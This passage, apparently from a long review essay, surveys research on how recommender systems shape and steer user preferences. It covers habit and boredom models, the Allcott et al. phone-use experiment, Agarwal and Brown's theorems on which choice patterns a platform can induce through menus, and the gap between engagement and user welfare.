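$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + g\,|z_t|\,\big(\mathrm{sgn}(z_t)\,v_t - \pi_t\big)$$

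where $\mathrm{sgn}(z_t)$ is 1 for a good surprise and −1 for a bad one. A good surprise moves her towards the item, and a bad one moves her towards its opposite. Suppose Ana's taste for chess is 0.8 and she rates a chess clip 0.8. If she had expected 0.5, her taste rises by about 0.006. If she had expected 1.1, it falls by about 0.052, nine times as much, because the opposite of chess is so much further from her current taste.

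Curmei and colleagues found less direct evidence for this rule. Most of the research is on animals, and the closest study they cite, of shoppers choosing between two online shops, gives no effect size for a single exposure. Their simulated users also swung between enthusiasm and boredom, a pattern they had not found in the psychology literature. They suggest the formula may need to change.

**Hedonic adaptation** is the return of happiness to a usual level after good or bad events. With $\bar\pi$ as the user's baseline tastes, the rule is

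$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + g\,(\bar\pi - \pi_t)$$

This pull toward baseline taste does not depend on what the platform recommends. The effects that Curmei and colleagues cite are fairly large. On a 100-point scale, people's happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points in three days, their liking for a song fell by 15 points between ten seconds and one minute into it, and their liking for a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. But these experiments were very short, and a person who likes a song less after a minute may just be tired of that song rather than returning to a baseline taste.

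The rules can operate together. If mere exposure has a speed of 0.1 and adaptation a speed of 0.01, a user who sees the same item forever ends up 91 percent of the way from her baseline to that item. When the exposure stops, adaptation removes half of the change in about 69 rounds.

### Tastes that move away from disliked items

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume that people react to an item according to whether they already like it. They represent the user's tastes $p$ and each item $q$ as arrows of length 1. The user's affinity for an item is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, so it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. After she sees an item, her tastes become

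$$\tilde p_{t+1} = p_t + \eta\,(p_t \cdot q_t)\,q_t$$

and the arrow is then shrunk or stretched back to length 1. Here $p_t \cdot q_t$ is her affinity and $\eta$ is the size of the step. If she likes the item, she moves towards it. If she dislikes it, she moves away.

When the platform keeps showing the same item, each round divides the tangent of the angle by $1 + \eta$. Suppose Ana's affinity for chess is 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees, and $\eta$ is 0.1. Her affinity rises to 0.83 after ten clips and 0.97 after twenty. If it starts at −0.17, it falls to −0.42 and then −0.76. In the long run she comes to love chess or to detest it, depending on whether her affinity started above or below zero. Mere exposure predicts that she would come to like chess even in the second case, if she saw enough of it. An experiment that showed random items to people who disliked them could therefore test one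 rule against the other.

In this model, the order of items can also change the outcome. Suppose Ana's tastes point at 0 degrees, puzzles at 45 and chess at 100. If the app shows her nothing but chess, she moves away from it for good. If it shows her four puzzle clips first, her tastes turn by almost 11 degrees. Chess is now slightly less than 90 degrees away, so she mildly likes it, and an unbroken run of chess clips will eventually make her a fan. (A platform could use such sequences deliberately, as the next section explains.)

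Because users come to like an item more after consuming something they already like, a platform can earn high ratings by repeatedly recommending almost any item a user mildly likes. Dean and Morgenstern warn that if users with different tastes all receive the same item near those tastes, they will converge on it, which the paper calls mode collapse. They also show that a suitable random mix of items can keep a user's tastes roughly where they started, if the catalogue is rich enough and her sensitivity declines over time. For example, two items on either side of her tastes can pull her in opposite directions and cancel out on average.

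### Getting tired of things

Dean and Morgenstern's model leaves out boredom, which is common in real life and has the opposite effect from habit. When people are bored, a break raises their later demand instead of lowering it. Suppose Ana's viewing follows $x = 16 - 0.3S$, so that each unit of stock reduces it by 0.3 hours. With $\delta = 0.5$, she again settles at 10 hours a week. But after a week of only 6 hours, she watches 11.2 hours, then 10.24, and her extra viewing over all later weeks adds up to 1.5 hours.

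The two effects can operate on the same person at different times. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022), a study of repeated music listening, reviews psychological research in which people's liking for a stimulus follows an inverted U. Liking rises over the first few exposures, peaks, and then falls with further exposure.

In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight describes a model he published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026, which is based on this curve. He contrasts it with Becker and Murphy's idea of consumption capital, in which experience of a good keeps raising the enjoyment it brings. In Knight's model, a listener needs some exposure to a style before she can appreciate it, but too much makes it stale. A platform may not be able to tell from her engagement which side of the peak she is on.

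A platform that observes only how much a listener currently enjoys a musical style can't tell whether she needs more of it or a rest from it. Suppose Ana's enjoyment of a style is $S(20-S)/10$, where $S$ is her stock of past listening. Half the stock fades each week, and each play adds 1. Her enjoyment peaks at 10, when her stock is 10, and is 6.4 when her stock is either 4 or 16. If her stock is 4, eight plays in a week would raise it to 10 and her enjoyment to its peak. If her stock is 16, a week with no plays would lower it to 8 and raise her enjoyment to 9.6.

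Knight describes two ways a platform can go wrong. It may understand the curve but judge its recommendations over weeks, when tastes take years to develop. Or it may treat engagement as a fixed measure of quality, without realising that its own past recommendations made the user familiar with the style or sick of it. Its predictions can then be very accurate even though it recommends good music until the user tires of it and never gives unfamiliar music a chance. Dolan (2026) explains in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* that this kind of recommender eventually stops exploring and never learns that resting a good item would restore the user's enjoyment. Knight tested the mathematics with 1,000 simulated trials but used no data on real listeners. His results follow from the inverted U, which has good support in psychology, and from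 his assumptions about how slowly tastes change and how platforms learn, which are harder to check.

In *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for both effects in logs from short-video apps. They fitted a habit-stock model to two datasets, one of 10,000 volunteers and the other of 1,411 users. Within a session, engagement first rose with accumulated watch time and later fell. By their measure, the rising phase averaged 6.7 minutes in one dataset and 4.9 in the other. The logs are weak evidence for their interpretation of this pattern as addiction, because a person who was simply in the mood for videos would also become more engaged as she found ones she liked. Part of the relationship is also built into the method, because they use watch time to explain a measure of engagement that includes the share of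 each video watched.

### Learning with fixed tastes

Perhaps Ana's tastes never change, and she just finds out what they are. *Preference Discovery*, an economics paper, starts from this possibility. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019) apply a similar idea to recommenders in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*. In their model, each item has a fixed value to each user, who learns that value only by trying the item. Similar items tend to have similar values, so a user who enjoys one film expects to like similar films more.

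In one example, four items are arranged in a circle, and the closer two items are, the more correlated their values. The user expects each item to have a value of 0, with a variance of 1. She tries one and finds that it is worth 0.5. She now expects its two neighbours to be worth 0.25 and the item opposite to be worth 0.125, so she picks a neighbour next. Her choices cluster around her first success, as they would if she had formed a habit.

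A bad first experience can also keep her near the item she tried. If item 0 is worth −0.5, she expects −0.25 from its neighbours and −0.125 from the far item. But she is more certain about the neighbours, whose variance has fallen to 0.75, compared with 0.94 for the far item. If she dislikes risk enough, she chooses a neighbour even though she expects to enjoy it less.

In this model, recommendations give users information. The platform combines what it knows about each item's general appeal with what the user believes. The resulting recommendations give her a reason to try unfamiliar kinds of item, so they can make her consumption more varied. Aridor and colleagues also simulated users for whom the values of similar items were uncorrelated. Users then learned nothing from one choice about the next, and there was little path dependence.

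Habit and learning can produce identical logs, but they should affect people's enjoyment of what they watch differently. Suppose a platform runs the earlier randomized chess experiment for a month, then asks everyone to predict how much they will enjoy a new chess clip and to rate it after watching. Users who saw no chess predict 3 out of 10 and then rate the clip 6. If the users who saw chess predict 6 and also rate it 6, they have learned what they like, but their tastes haven't changed. If they rate it 8, the earlier clips have made them enjoy chess more, though this could be because they now understand the game better, which is a different kind of learning. The platform could also give people reliable information about the clip without showing them any chess. If learning is the whole explanation, the information should change their choices about as much as watching chess did.

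Ordinary platform logs don't contain such predictions or ratings. Aridor and colleagues argue that platforms should collect data on users' beliefs, partly because recommending a sequel does little for someone who already expects to like it.

### Paying people to use their phones less

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) provide direct evidence of habit in *Digital Addiction*. In spring 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day at the start.

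Allcott and colleagues offered a random quarter of participants a bonus of $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use of the apps over three weeks, up to $150. This works out at $2.50 for each hour not spent on the apps. The group reduced its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent, compared with participants who had no bonus. It still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Satiation would have made people use the apps more after cutting down.

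These figures fit a habit stock that loses about 70 percent of its size every three weeks. Each reduction is then about 64 percent of the one before it, compared with 80 percent in Ana's example. If the pattern continued, the later reductions would add up to almost as much as the original one. But the two measurements after the payments were used to estimate two features of the habit, so they can't show whether it fades in this way. On the estimated pattern, use eventually returns to its old level, so the habit is state dependence without lock-in. The experiment measured total time on the apps, so it doesn't show whether watching chess leads to more chess.

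It also doesn't prove that the participants' tastes had changed. Allcott and colleagues point out that the persistence could come from learning, or from connections with friends that weakened during the three weeks. The apps' recommenders kept running throughout and may also have contributed. The bonus group's lower activity gave them less recent data, which could have made that group's feeds less appealing.

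The experiment also tested foresight. Participants learned about the bonus three weeks before it began, so those who took the habit into account should have cut down early, as Ana did when she knew that a charge was coming. The model predicts that participants would have cut their use by 16 minutes a day if they had fully taken the habit into account. They actually cut it by about 2 minutes, or 12 percent of that. This figure covers only the second half of the waiting period, because foresight should have the strongest effect closer to the payments. Use fell by more in the first half. Participants adjusted this little even though they knew about the habit. When Allcott and colleagues asked them to predict their use after the bonus ended, their predictions closely matched the actual effect.

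To measure self-control problems, Allcott and colleagues gave a random 60 percent of participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app. The tool was optional, but in the last three weeks of the study, 78 percent still had limits that would have restricted their original use. Access to the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. About half of the time saved went to other apps on their phones, which did not happen with the bonus. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

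The best-known result, that self-control problems cause 31 percent of use, comes from the model. At first, the limits reduced use by about 24 minutes a day, which Allcott and colleagues assume is the full immediate effect of removing temptation. Lower use then weakens the habit, which lowers use further. With their estimates, the habit roughly doubles the long-run effect to 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent of the 153 minutes of daily use. If this doubling were right, the effect of the limits should have grown during the study, but it shrank slightly. Participants may have lost some of their motivation to use the tool, or habits may respond differently to limits than to payments. However, most of the alternative assumptions that Allcott and colleagues tried gave a figure higher than 31 percent.

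Both treatments lowered participants' scores on a smartphone addiction scale. The bonus also raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly through better concentration. The limits raised it by 0.04, an increase that could be due to chance.

In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) return to these results and emphasise how much people differ. Self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. They estimate the loss from overuse at about $20.3 billion a year across the United States, but note that people can use a service more than they would like and still gain a great deal from it. They cite estimates that individual platforms are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to American users.

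The brief also lists reasons for caution. The experiment took place at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when people were using their phones more than usual, and before short-video feeds became so popular. The participants chose to take part, although adjusting the sample to resemble the American population increases the estimated effect of self-control problems. The surveys guided people through setting their limits, and the tool would probably have had less effect without that guidance. The participants were all adults, with an average age of 34. The effects were similar among those under 30, but the study can't show how strongly habits form in teenagers.

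## What a sequence of menus can make a person choose

If what Ana watches today changes what she wants tomorrow, whoever builds her menus has some control over her tastes. Agarwal and Brown (2022) asked how far that control extends. They proved theorems about a simple model, so their answers are exact but depend on the model's assumptions.

### The model

In each round, a platform shows Ana a menu of $k$ of its $n$ items. She picks one by the proportional rule, and her pick updates her memory vector, which determines her scores for the next round. The platform sees her picks, so it always knows her memory vector, but at first it doesn't know the preference model that turns the vector into scores.

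Each pick earns the platform a reward, such as ad revenue. Rewards can change from round to round in any way, and the platform learns only what the chosen item earned. If Ana picks a cooking clip, the platform never learns what the football clip beside it would have earned. The theorems have to hold even if the rewards change in whatever way hurts the platform most.

The platform must also keep Ana's choices varied. Agarwal and Brown measure variety by entropy,

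$$H(v) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \log v_i$$

where $v_i$ is item $i$'s share of her picks. Entropy is 0 if she always picks the same item, 4.6 if she spreads her picks evenly over 100 items, and 6.9 if she spreads them over 1,000. The diversity constraint is a minimum entropy for her picks as a whole. A platform might want this for commercial reasons, since advertisers may decide to pay less for content deep in a rabbit hole.

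Regret measures how well the platform does. It compares the platform's total reward with what the best fixed pattern of choices in some benchmark set $S$ would have earned:

$$\text{regret} = \max_{x \in S} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i\, r_t(i) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(i_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $r_t(i)$ is what the platform earns if Ana picks item $i$ in round $t$, $x_i$ is item $i$'s share in the benchmark pattern, and $i_t$ is the item Ana picks. If the best pattern would have earned $50 and the platform earned $45, its regret is $5. A good method's regret grows more slowly than $T$, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

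The result then depends on the benchmark. Many problems of this kind use the single best option, but that would be unfair here. If Ana scores all items equally and each menu has ten items, she will pick any one item at most a tenth of the time, even if the platform always shows it.

### Which patterns are within reach

A platform can choose its menus by lottery, for instance showing one menu 70 percent of the time and another 30 percent. Each lottery produces a pattern of choices, and a pattern is realizable now if some lottery produces it given Ana's current scores.

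Agarwal and Brown (2024), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, a sequel to the first paper, give a quick test for this. To produce a pattern $x$ when the scores are $s$, each item needs a certain menu time:

$$\mu_i = \frac{k\, x_i / s_i}{\sum_{j} x_j / s_j}$$

The pattern is realizable now exactly when no item needs a menu time above 1. Menu time is roughly the fraction of menus that must include the item, but an appearance on a menu with weak competition counts as more menu time. An item needs a lot of menu time if the platform wants Ana to pick it often and she doesn't much like it. The limit is 1 because the platform can't do more for an item than put it on every menu.

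Suppose Ana's scores for three items are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each menu shows two of the items, and the platform wants her to pick each item a third of the time. The menu times are 0.39, 0.65 and 0.97, all below 1, so the platform can do this. It shows items 2 and 3 on 52.8 percent of menus, items 1 and 3 on 42.8 percent, and items 1 and 2 on 4.4 percent. Item 3, her least favourite, is therefore on 95.6 percent of menus.

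If the scores are instead 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an equal split is impossible because the third item would need a menu time of 1.33, and the maximum is 1. Ana picks the third item most often if the platform always shows it with item 2. Her chance of picking it is then 0.1 / 0.4, or 25 percent.

But Ana's scores change as she makes choices, so a pattern that is realizable today may not be next month. Agarwal and Brown therefore define a smaller set, the patterns that are realizable from every possible history. Some lottery over menus will produce such a pattern in the next round, whatever Ana has picked before.

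The set of patterns realizable from every history can be empty. Suppose her scores follow the earlier floor rule, $\lambda + (1-\lambda)v$, with $\lambda = 0.1$. If she has never picked item 1 and has split her picks evenly between the other two, the scores are 0.1, 0.55 and 0.55. She will then pick item 1 at most 15 percent of the time. Each of the three items has a history like this, so a pattern realizable from every history can give each item at most 15 percent. The three shares must add up to 100 percent, so no such pattern exists.

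A bigger catalogue makes an even spread easier to produce because each item needs a smaller share of the choices. Suppose there are 1,000 items, menus of $k = 10$, and scores that always lie between 0.1 and 1. The hardest history for an even spread leaves one item at 0.1 and all the others at 1. By the menu-time test, an even spread over $m$ items is still possible if the minimum score is at least $(k-1)/(m-1)$. The platform can therefore always produce an even spread over any 91 items, but not always over 50.

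### Two benchmarks that no platform can match

A more ambitious benchmark would be the best pattern that is realizable at the start, when Ana's memory is spread evenly over all the items. Agarwal and Brown prove that no method can keep up with this benchmark. Their proof uses an example where earning money early weakens her taste for the items that earn money later.

The catalogue is large, each menu has two items, and every score starts at about 0.5. As item 1 takes up more of Ana's memory, her score for it rises and her score for item 2 falls to about $0.5(1 - v_1)$. Her scores for the other items stay at 0.5. In the first half of the rounds, only item 1 pays, at 1 cent. In the second half, only item 2 pays, at, say, 30 cents.

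At the start, a menu of items 1 and 2 produces an even split. A platform that could maintain that split would average half a cent a round in the first half and 15 cents in the second. But if Ana chooses item 1 in every round of the first half, her score for item 2 is close to zero at halfway. Even if the platform then shows item 2 on every menu and never shows item 1 again, item 1 still makes up half of her memory at the end. By then, her score for item 2 has risen only to 0.25, against 0.5 for whatever appears beside it. Her chance of choosing item 2 therefore never exceeds one third in the second half, and averages at most about 23 percent.

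After an even split in the first half, item 2's chance still reaches only 43 percent by the end. The platform can protect item 2 by keeping item 1 off the menu, but then it gives up the early income. Whatever it does, it falls short of the benchmark by at least a quarter of a cent per round on average, even if it knows the preference model and all the rewards in advance. This is because the benchmark describes what Ana would do if her tastes stayed as they were on the first day.

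The best fixed lottery over menus is also too ambitious a benchmark, because a platform may have to commit itself before it knows which choices will be rewarded. In Agarwal and Brown's example, menus again have two items. Ana's scores for items b and c each rise with that item's share of her memory, while her score for every other item, including a, falls as b's share rises.

Suppose a and b each pay 1 cent for the first 1,000 rounds. In the next 500 rounds, c may pay 10 cents, while b pays nothing and any other choice costs the platform 10 cents. If the platform shows a and b in each of the first 1,000 rounds, it earns $10. By then a and b each make up about half of Ana's memory, and she has never picked c. If the minimum score is 0.01, she picks c about 2 percent of the time when it appears beside b. The platform can then expect about 12 picks of c in the last 500 rounds, which brings its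 total to $11.20.

A platform that showed b and c from the beginning would earn only $5 in the early rounds, but on average the person would choose c in half of the late rounds, bringing in another $25. If the late payments for c never arrive, and other choices cost the platform nothing, it ends up with $5 instead of the $10 it could have had. The platform can't wait to find out whether c will pay, because 500 rounds are too few to undo a history of 1,000. Showing c in a fixed fraction of the early rounds also loses a fixed fraction of the early income if c never pays.

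### What the platform can do

Agarwal and Brown's main positive result is a method whose regret grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, measured against the best pattern that is realizable from every history and satisfies the diversity constraint. Ignoring constants, the average shortfall per round is about 10 percent of the maximum reward after 10,000 rounds, 3 percent after a million and 1 percent after 100 million. A million clips is a lifetime's viewing, so for steering one individual, the result shows what is possible in principle.

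The method first learns Ana's preferences. It evens out her memory by always showing the items she has picked least, then moves her memory to several nearby points. At each point it shows a series of menus that share one item and measures how often she picks the others relative to that item. It then fits a preference model to her choices. In each later round, it sets a target pattern, uses the model to work out which lottery over menus will produce it, and shifts the target towards items that have brought high rewards.

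This works under two conditions. One is dispersion, meaning every score stays above a minimum $\lambda$, whatever the history. Without it, the platform could neither learn about an item that Ana never picks nor get her to pick it. Agarwal and Brown require $\lambda$ to be at least $k^2/n$, which is 0.1 with $n = 1{,}000$ items and menus of $k = 10$.

The other condition is local learnability, which means the platform can work out how Ana would behave after any history by watching her in a small range of histories. For example, if an item's score is a quadratic function of its share, three accurate measurements close together determine the whole curve. Some functions that rise and fall in cycles also qualify, so the condition allows for people who go through phases. Functions made of separate pieces, such as many neural networks, do not qualify, because measurements on one piece give no information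 about the next.

The platform has to learn locally because, when memory never fades, the mix of a person's past picks changes very slowly. Suppose Ana has made 1,000 picks, 80 percent of them cooking and the rest football. To see how she behaves at 40 percent cooking, the platform needs her to make another 1,000 picks, none of them cooking. Returning to 80 percent then takes 4,000 picks, all of them cooking. Each round trip multiplies the length of her history by six, so after two she has made 36,000 picks. Agarwal and Brown prove that any method that needs to visit many widely separated histories can take exponentially many rounds, even if the platform can force each pick.

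Diverse patterns remain achievable for the same reason that a bigger catalogue helps. With a minimum score of 0.1, an item that Ana dislikes gets at least 1.1 percent of her picks if it is on every menu of ten. An even spread over 1,000 items needs only 0.1 percent from each. Agarwal and Brown extend this to all patterns of sufficiently high entropy by approximating them with combinations of even spreads over large groups of items. The approximation is necessary because a high-entropy pattern can still include one very popular item. For example, Ana could pick one item 20 percent of the time and spread the rest evenly over the other 999, for an entropy of 6.0 out of a possible 6.9. If she came to dislike that item, no menu could keep it at 20 percent.

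The formal theorem also has much stricter requirements than these examples. It covers patterns whose entropy is within $g$ of the maximum and shows that each is close to one that is always realizable, meaning that only a fraction of roughly $\tau$ of the choices would have to change. The minimum score must be at least $k^2 e^{g/\tau}/n$, with $\tau$ no smaller than $e^{-g}$. With menus of ten, $g = 2$ and $\tau = 0.14$, the catalogue would need about 160 million items even if every score were always 1. The theorem establishes a link between diversity and control but gives little guidance on how much diversity a real platform would need.

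The guarantee can also be weak for the item the platform most wants to sell. Suppose Ana's score for the best-paying item stays at 0.01 while all the others score 1. Even if the platform puts that item on every menu of ten, she picks it only 0.11 percent of the time, so the platform can have low regret and still sell almost none of it.

### When old choices fade

The sequel replaces the plain average with a memory that fades. Each new pick multiplies the weight of every older one by the same number, such as 0.99. The memory horizon is one divided by the fraction of weight lost with each pick. Here it is 100 picks, so roughly the last 100 picks dominate Ana's memory. The habit stock works the same way, but here the fading applies to each item's share.

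With this change, the platform no longer needs local learnability. Agarwal and Brown assume only that preferences are smooth, meaning that a small change in memory makes a small change in scores. The platform measures Ana's scores, uses them while her memory stays close to what it was, and then measures again. If the memory horizon is $T^c$, regret against the always-realizable patterns grows roughly as $T^{1-c/4}$. When the horizon is as long as the whole history ($c = 1$), this is $T^{3/4}$, the same rate as in the earlier paper.

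A bigger change comes from also assuming that people like what is familiar. Agarwal and Brown call preferences scale-bounded if each item's score stays within a fixed factor $\sigma$ of the floor rule:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\big((1-\lambda)v_i + \lambda\big) \;\le\; s_i \;\le\; \sigma\big((1-\lambda)v_i + \lambda\big)$$

With $\sigma = 1$, the scores follow the floor rule exactly. With $\sigma = 2$, each score can be anywhere from half to twice what the rule gives. If $\sigma$ is not too large, the platform can now compete with any pattern of choices except those too close to the extremes, because every target must include a small amount, $\varphi = 4k\lambda\sigma^2$, of an even spread over the catalogue. With menus of ten, $\lambda = 0.001$ and $\sigma = 1$, this amount is 4 percent, so the platform can aim for a pattern in which Ana picks one particular item about 96 percent of the time.

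This can happen quickly. Suppose the catalogue has 1,000 items, Ana's scores follow the floor rule with these numbers, her memory horizon is 100 picks, and she has only ever watched cooking. The platform stops showing her cooking and fills every menu with chess and the nine other items she has picked least. All ten score 0.001, so she picks chess 10 percent of the time, and her first chess pick takes ten menus on average. That pick raises her score for chess to 0.011 and her chance of picking it again to 55 percent. After about 300 menus, chess typically makes up more than 90 percent of her memory. If the platform then offers her a menu of just cooking and chess, she picks chess about 95 percent of the time, up from about 0.1 percent at the start.

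Fading matters because the platform may later want to steer Ana toward something else. With a horizon of 100, moving her from chess to gardening takes about 300 menus, however long she has been a user. If her memory never faded and she had already made 100,000 picks, one gardening pick would barely change her score, and the platform would need more than 3,000 menus just to raise the chance that she picks gardening to 55 percent. Without fading, each change of direction takes longer as her history grows, until the platform can no longer exploit a late change in rewards.

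A very short memory causes a different problem, because Ana's scores change while the platform is still measuring them. Agarwal and Brown's bound on regret is lowest, again at about $T^{3/4}$, when the memory horizon is about the square root of the number of rounds, or 100 picks over 10,000 rounds.

*Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control* (Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2024) treats the same problem as a control problem, like steering a vehicle. It assumes that the platform knows the preference model and learns after each round what reward every item would have brought. It also removes the randomness by updating Ana's memory with her probability of picking each item instead of her actual pick. Regret then grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, both against the always-realizable patterns and against the nearly full range that scale-bounded preferences allow. After a million rounds,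 the average shortfall would be about 0.1 percent instead of 3 percent, again ignoring constants. Much of the platform's regret in the earlier results therefore comes from not knowing Ana's preferences or what reward the other items would have brought.

Brown and colleagues also show that, roughly, a platform can't keep earning the reward of a memory state if it can't hold the person's memory near that state. The platform may be able to push Ana's memory briefly to a profitable mix, but if every available menu then moves her memory away, it can't earn that mix's reward round after round.

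### Knowing everything and still not knowing what to do

If a person's preferences are not scale-bounded, a platform could try to go beyond the always-realizable patterns by looking for one that can sustain itself. A pattern can sustain itself if, once Ana's memory matches it, some lottery over menus will keep producing it. Agarwal and Brown show that finding the best such pattern is NP-hard, even if the rewards never change and the platform has a complete description of her preferences. This means the problem is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has a fast general method.

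Their proof builds a well-known puzzle into Ana's tastes. A host wants to invite as many guests as possible without inviting any two who dislike each other, which can be extremely hard when the guest list is long and there are many feuds. In the proof, each guest becomes an item in the catalogue, items clash when the matching guests dislike each other, and the platform earns a reward only when Ana chooses chess. Her score for chess rises with the number of other items that are prominent in her memory, but falls to the minimum if any two of those items clash. The platform can therefore find the best history to give her only by solving the host's puzzle, and even getting very close to the best reward is NP-hard.

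This is a worst-case result. It rules out a fast method that works for every possible preference model, but nobody has shown that real tastes contain puzzles of this kind. A platform could also make a good profit from a pattern that is far from the best.

Very short memories create another barrier. Suppose each new pick cuts the weight of older ones to a quarter. The latest pick then outweighs all the earlier ones combined, and Ana's memory vector reveals the exact order of her recent picks. With 1,024 items, there are about $10^{15}$ possible sequences of the last five. Agarwal and Brown construct preferences in which each sequence has its own secret set of other items that the platform should show beside the one item that yields a reward. A menu with the wrong set loses at least a quarter of the expected reward. Ana keeps arriving at sequences the platform has never seen, so its experience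 is almost useless, and its regret grows in proportion to $T$ for an extremely long time.

Scale-bounded preferences remove this barrier as well. The platform chooses a target item and shows it on every menu beside the items least present in Ana's memory. As the target becomes more familiar, she chooses it more often, so the platform doesn't need to learn her preference model. The method's regret grows roughly as $T^{5/6}$, provided the rewards stay statistically stable for long enough to compare one target with another. The range of possible targets is also somewhat narrower.

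### Can a platform make people want anything?

The theorems show that a platform generally can't make a person choose whatever it wants by controlling the sequence of menus. It can't get an item chosen more often than the item's menu-time limit allows, can't always undo a history it has created, and may be unable to work out which history to create. Agarwal and Brown warn that their model doesn't imply a platform can manipulate a user into any set of scores, since many sets may be unreachable under her preference model.

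For some people and some kinds of content, however, the platform can produce almost any pattern of choices. It can do this with Ana if her liking grows with familiarity and the influence of her old choices fades. Agarwal and Brown point out that researchers often make both assumptions when they model preferences. In the chess example, Ana ends up choosing chess over cooking even when she can have either, so the platform has done more than hide the alternatives.

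The result depends heavily on the assumption about familiarity. Suppose Ana gets bored, as listeners do in the research on repeated music, and her score for chess falls to 0.05 once it makes up 96 percent of her memory. The floor rule would give it a score of about 0.96, so $\sigma$ would have to be at least 19. With 1,000 items and menus of ten, the theorem allows a $\sigma$ of no more than about 7, so it doesn't cover Ana. It also doesn't cover a user who moves further from something she dislikes each time she sees it, as in Dean and Morgenstern's model. A platform's power over a person therefore depends on how her tastes respond to repeated exposure, which the theorems take as given.

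It also depends on what changes those tastes. In Agarwal and Brown's model, an item has no effect on Ana unless she picks it. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) assumes instead that tastes shift towards whatever the platform recommends, in steps that shrink to zero over time. Its justification is that first experiences tend to have the most impact and established preferences tend to settle. The platform then wouldn't have to wait for Ana's first chess pick, so it would have more power over a new user, but its power over an established one would keep declining.

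Some researchers now treat steering as a design goal. *Trajectory-Based Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes recommenders that guide a user from a starting state to a target state through a series of recommendations, while leaving the choices to her. The results above suggest checking whether such a system's target is reachable from the user's current state, and whether some set of menus could keep her at the target.

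### What the model leaves out

**User welfare.** Regret in these theorems refers to the platform's payoff. The model doesn't measure how well off Ana is, and her scores describe only what she will pick. If a language course and a gambling channel pay the platform the same, it has no reason to prefer leading her to one over the other.

Ana picks something from every menu and always comes back for the next one. In the chess example, she sees an average of ten menus with nothing familiar on them before she first picks chess. If she had a 5 percent chance of leaving for good at each of these menus, she would have about a 40 percent chance of leaving over ten of them.

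*Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) studies a platform that risks losing users while it is still learning what type of user it has. The best policy must eventually become greedy, recommending whatever has the highest immediate payoff. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) explains why. Once the platform is almost certain of a user's type, its next recommendation makes little difference to the future, so it should show the category that this type likes most. These results assume that users' tastes are fixed. If a recommendation could change what the user likes, it would also affect the future, a case that *Modeling Churn* leaves to later work.

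*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who, unlike Ana, notice that the platform is steering them and respond by clicking less. Suppose a user's own opinion on some issue is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the platform keeps recommending content at 0.8, and in the long run she gives the two equal weight. If she keeps clicking at the same rate, her opinion drifts to 0.5. If she gradually stops clicking, it returns to 0.2, but she loses whatever she enjoyed about the content. She can also cut back enough to keep the drift within a limit she accepts. Whether clicking less is worthwhile depends on how much she values the content compared with keeping her own opinion.

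A platform has less power over such users than Agarwal and Brown's theorems suggest, because heavy steering reduces the engagement the platform relies on. But this limit applies only if users notice the drift. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people predicted their later use accurately but did very little in advance to change it.

**Other users.** Agarwal and Brown model one person at a time and list groups of people with related preferences as an open problem. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), a user who eventually stops clicking no longer takes in the recommendations directly, so her opinion drifts less. This protection is limited because the people around her still influence her, and the platform may be steering them too.

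A platform with many users may also care about what they do in combination. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) models users who learn by trial and error which action works best after each recommendation. The paper defines steering potential as the fraction of all possible combinations of actions that the platform can bring about. If two users each have three possible actions, and recommendations can lead each of them to only two, the platform can produce four of the nine combinations, or 44 percent. A wider range of possible recommendations can raise that fraction, but the platform may have to vary its recommendations over time to produce the combination it wants. Even then, the platform is not generally guaranteed to be able to move the group from any starting point to any other.

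## When engagement and user welfare come apart

Steering Ana's choices does her no harm if the platform steers her towards things that are good for her. The usual reason to expect this is revealed preference, the idea in economics that what people choose is evidence of what they want. Applied to a platform, the argument is that maximising engagement serves users because people choose what is best for them and the platform records their choices accurately.

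A listener's past choices are good evidence of which songs she would enjoy, so personalization saves her time and can find songs she would never have come across. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalized rankings made consumers substantially better off than a ranking by bestsellers, although some gained more than others. The experiment measured this benefit as consumer surplus, the value of a purchase to the buyer beyond its price. Economists usually estimate consumer surplus from what people choose, so this evidence is most convincing where people choose well.

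The premise about records is true in a narrow sense. A server can log to the second how long Ana watched, but not how much she gained from watching or what she would otherwise have done with the time, and the conclusion depends on both. The premise that people choose what is best for them has more obvious exceptions. If Allcott and colleagues are right that self-control problems cause 31 percent of the use of the apps they studied, that premise fails for a large part of the time people spend on those apps.

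### An impulsive self and a reflective self

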